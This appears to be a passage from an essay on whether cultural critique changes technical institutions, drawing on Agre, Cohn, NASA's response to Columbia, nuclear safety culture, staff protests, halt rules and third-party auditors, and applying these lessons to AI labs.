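The field carried on much as before, even though Weizenbaum was right about where some of the technology was heading. He had predicted that governments would use speech recognition to eavesdrop, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that America's National Security Agency was using it to search phone calls. People now tell their troubles to ChatGPT, though nobody had to test it as a therapy first. Weizenbaum's influence has mostly been outside AI research. Berlin, for example, has had a Weizenbaum Institute for the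 study of digital society since 2017.

### Agre's attempt from inside

Philip Agre tried to change AI by building it differently. In a memoir of his doctoral years at MIT, Agre (1997) describes a field that assumed an intelligent machine should make a plan and then carry it out. He wrote detailed notes on everyday routines and concluded that people mostly improvise in familiar surroundings. He read philosophy and anthropology to find words for this, and at first misread them as specifications for machines.

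Agre's colleagues told him that if his ideas were better, he should write programs that solved problems better than theirs. He thought a healthy field should also have room for criticism that doesn't come with a working system. And he found their demand almost impossible to meet, because if he wrote a program that didn't plan, someone could always describe it as planning and conclude that he had done nothing new.

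Agre and David Chapman did write such programs, including Pengi, which played a video game by improvising. Agre later realised that Pengi still relied on one of the assumptions he was trying to escape. It viewed the game from above and had no body, so it wasn't really located anywhere in the world it acted on.

Other researchers cited the Pengi paper widely, but Agre suspected that his arguments weren't the main reason. Under the Strategic Computing Initiative, the American military had become interested in battlefield robots that could cope with surprises, and research on improvisation suited that interest. He stopped believing in revolutions and became a social scientist. Instead, he recommended a "critical technical practice", in which researchers treat technical failures as clues to their own mistaken assumptions.

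Agre's experience wasn't unique. Malik and Malik (2021), in *Critical Technical Awakenings*, discuss other computer scientists who describe "waking up" from a narrow technical outlook. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, credits Agre with "compelling technical practice to become reflexive", or to examine its own assumptions. That is generous, because most of the field gave up hand-written rules and plans only when neural networks began to beat them on tests. The demand from Agre's colleagues may have been unfair, but it was a good guide to what would change their minds.

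### Cohn among the nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, attended a two-week workshop taught by experts in nuclear strategy, and then spent a year at a university centre where such experts worked. She published the results in 1987 as *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*. The strategists talked about "clean bombs" and "collateral damage". Cohn learned the language and, to her alarm, enjoyed it. It was quick and playful, and it made her feel in control of the subject.

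But she had trouble using the language to say what she believed. It had no word for peace, and the nearest equivalent was "strategic stability". Its calculations were about weapons rather than people, so a side could be counted as ahead in a nuclear war because it had more missiles left. When she used ordinary English instead, the strategists treated her as ignorant.

Cohn's experience offers an explanation for calm talk about extinction that "The Possessed Machines" overlooks. She had learned to talk like an expert, and her fear receded while she talked that way, though she hadn't lost her conscience. If the same thing happens at AI labs, it is easier to fix than a damaged character. A lab could require its staff to state in plain words, in every risk report, how many people might die.

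Scholars of international relations still teach the essay, and feminist work of this kind influenced some of the campaigners behind the 2017 United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, but Mikhail Gorbachev, Ronald Reagan and years of mass protest explain that much better than an academic article does. Cohn suspected that the strategists' reasoning often hid the real reasons for decisions. If so, changing their language might not have changed the decisions.

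### What NASA did after Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them.

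The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compared Columbia with Challenger. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan attributes her theory's influence above all to the analogy between the two accidents, but also to her professional standing and to conversations and networks. She has said elsewhere that NASA never called her when her book on Challenger came out in 1996.

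The board recommended giving engineers authority over technical requirements, independent of the shuttle programme's schedule and budget. NASA had set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the board found that the programmes it was supposed to check still funded it. In 2003 NASA founded an Engineering and Safety Center that could run its own tests. NASA also began to inspect each shuttle's heat shield in orbit.

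The first shuttle to fly after the accident, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year. NASA lost no more crews before it retired the shuttle in 2011, but that is only weak evidence that shuttle flights had become safer. It had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, there would still have been a 68% chance that all 22 remaining flights would end safely.

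There are better signs that some of the lesson lasted. In January 2021, on the 35th anniversary of the Challenger accident, Vaughan spoke about her book on a NASA panel that included the director of the Johnson Space Center. In August 2024, NASA decided to bring Boeing's faulty Starliner capsule home empty rather than risk its two astronauts. NASA's head, Bill Nelson, explained that the agency had lost two shuttles because it lacked a culture in which information could come forward. But NASA had launched the astronauts in June despite a known helium leak.

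### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their 1986 report on Chernobyl, and in 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that make safety an overriding priority. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded an association to review one another's plants.

American operators had started something similar in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Their institute grades each plant and shows the grades to the other companies' chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. A serious accident at one plant could have led the government to close them all, so every company had a reason to worry about the worst plant. Unplanned shutdowns of American reactors fell steeply over the next two decades, though better equipment and stricter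 regulation probably helped too.

The improvement was incomplete. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection. The Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, after the industry had been talking about safety culture for a quarter of a century. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator.

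The sociologist Susan Silbey doubts that talk of safety culture does much good by itself. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) argues that companies often measure safety culture by the attitudes of individual workers, particularly those with the least authority. This puts the responsibility on a technician instead of the executive who sets the schedule. It can also make a dangerous technology look manageable when doing without it would be safer. Use of the phrase still spread quickly. *Talking about safety and culture* reports that more than 2,250 articles used it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade.

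Kroll and colleagues repeated Silbey's argument in 2026 when they warned against treating culture as an operating system. Silbey sees culture as emerging from how people work together, including their conflicts and differences in power, so she thinks nobody can reliably use it to prevent accidents. She thinks groups with opposing interests can make a technology safer if each is strong enough to check the others. On that view, the nuclear operators' grades and insurance premiums probably did more for safety than their definition of safety culture. For AI labs, the most promising reforms would be those that give someone outside the launch team the power to say no.

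### Pressure from the staff

AI companies depend on scarce researchers, so a critique that changes where those researchers want to work could hurt a lab more than a bad review would. The clearest precedent is at Google, where in 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

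The staff therefore won a real change that lasted less than seven years. This kind of pressure can also backfire. If critics persuade only careful people to stay away from a lab, the lab will hire from everyone else. Labs are also handing more of their research to AI models, which makes them less dependent on researchers who might resign.

### Halt rules and official sceptics

Activists who can't persuade a lab to pause now could still ask it to publish a halt procedure, including the conditions under which it would stop. Outsiders could then compare the lab's behaviour with what it promised. According to the handbook for site reliability engineering, limits on downtime take the politics out of launch decisions. Kroll and colleagues think these limits only move the politics elsewhere and make it more formal.

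OpenAI halted training within weeks of adopting such a rule, which shows that these rules can work. But a company can rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did, or fail to use them. Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop a job that looked unsafe, but on 20 April 2010 the crew explained away worrying results from a pressure test and carried on. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people.

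A lab could also employ what Kroll and colleagues call "curmudgeons", people who look for ways a system could fail. One study they cite found a sociologist particularly valuable in this role. A safety case gives curmudgeons a definite claim to attack. Kroll and colleagues also suggest the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons. This lets people mention a worry without seeming to oppose the project.

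Like other dissenters, these sceptics need protection and real influence. They also need independence and access to information. Before the Columbia disaster, NASA's safety staff officially held this kind of role but lacked independence.

### Consultants, auditors and the White House Accord

Safety consultants from aviation or nuclear power would recognise familiar warning signs and wouldn't have friends at every lab. A group that distrusts the labs could offer to pay for a consultant whom both sides accept, and a lab that refused would look as if it had something to hide. But a consultant can only advise, and may study whatever is easiest to measure. In 2004 NASA hired Behavioral Science Technology to help change its culture, and the firm began by surveying staff attitudes, the approach Silbey criticises.

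Auditors may soon have a more formal role. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

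It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit whatever the true figure. In the experiment, a random half of the factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

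AI companies that hire their own auditors will give those auditors the same reason to be lenient. A government could copy the Gujarat scheme fairly cheaply, but rechecking the auditors' work would be harder because two competent testers may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again.

### Public pressure

Voters can frighten politicians into regulating the labs, and there are signs that this has begun. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that policymakers in Washington had been dismissing AI models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns in text. She said that between her visits in February and March 2026, they began urgently looking for ideas because their constituents were worried.

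But most people can't directly influence a lab. Sun thinks this is why they protest against data centres and boo speakers at graduations, even though these may not be the best ways to make AI safer. Blocking a data centre might slow a lab down without making it more careful. There has also been violence. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and someone fired shots at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre.

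Sun contrasts this with the automation of factories in the twentieth century. Many factory workers then had unions, which could negotiate wage rises tied to the machines' higher output. Most office workers today have no union. A union could negotiate over jobs and pay, but it would have less to offer someone who fears extinction, because a company can't compensate people for that.

### A different idea of good work

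Cohn thought critics also had to offer compelling alternatives to the strategists' view of the world. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit similarly calls for "smart, viable pro-human ideologies", and warns that those that depend on denying AI's abilities will fail as the technology improves.

Ideals can change what engineers do even when nobody is checking, because most engineers want to be good at their jobs. Kroll and colleagues point out that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine", because safety is already part of what it means to be a good engineer or doctor. One of Kulveit's readers similarly noted that bakers don't have to advertise their bread as free of anthrax.

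Those professions don't rely on ideals alone. Doctors who are reckless with patients can lose their licence to practise, but AI researchers don't need a licence. Ideals also take a long time to spread, and the labs expect to build AGI soon.

### Has a lab ever credited its critics?

No frontier lab seems to have publicly credited a cultural critique with a change. OpenAI has attributed its new safety rules to incidents and its models' growing abilities. The nearest case came in 2024, when OpenAI promised to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements after Vox reported on them. But a company can cancel the terms of a contract much more easily than it can respond to the charge that everyone who works there thinks alike.

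The lack of credit doesn't prove a lack of influence. Companies rarely credit their critics, and someone who had read Vaughan could have helped write a lab's halt rule without mentioning her. NASA acknowledged her ideas so openly partly because an official inquiry had already adopted them.

### Does critique harden the camps?

Richard Ngo called Kulveit's essay a new weapon for the safety side, which another reader took to mean that it escalated the conflict. Supporters and opponents of faster AI development had been psychologising each other for years, but Ngo considered the essay much more sophisticated than calling doomers neurotic. If supporters of faster development replied in kind, both sides could end up explaining each other's motives instead of answering the arguments.

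Ngo would have preferred three separate pieces: a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then the arguments against successionism, and then an explanation of its appeal. He admitted to making a similar mistake when he introduced a general idea about power through an essay on "wokeness", which he was now reluctant to send to people who might not share his politics.

Several readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* defended it. One argued that people in AI who openly want to replace the human race endanger it, so it is worth explaining how someone comes to hold that view. Another wrote that survival means winning, which "requires good ammunition". Kulveit replied that abstract theories confuse readers without an example. In his experience, explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it, so any example would have annoyed somebody. That is a reasonable defence of using an example,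 but the people he most needs to reach may still stop reading once they feel insulted.

The 1976 dispute supports Ngo's view. McCarthy himself noticed that exchanging polemics had drawn attention to verbal slips and away from each man's better arguments. Agre later suggested one reason such exchanges go badly. He found that people who have never learned to think of habits and language as shaping a group's beliefs tend to hear any analysis of their culture as an accusation of bad faith.

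Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster was easier for its subjects to accept because she described competent people who had mostly followed the rules. NASA's managers could invite her to speak without admitting to anything worse than a common human failing. Critics of the AI labs could likewise argue for a halt rule or an independent auditor without comparing anyone to Stavrogin. But tactful critics are also easy to ignore, and Columbia broke up seven years after Vaughan's book was published.
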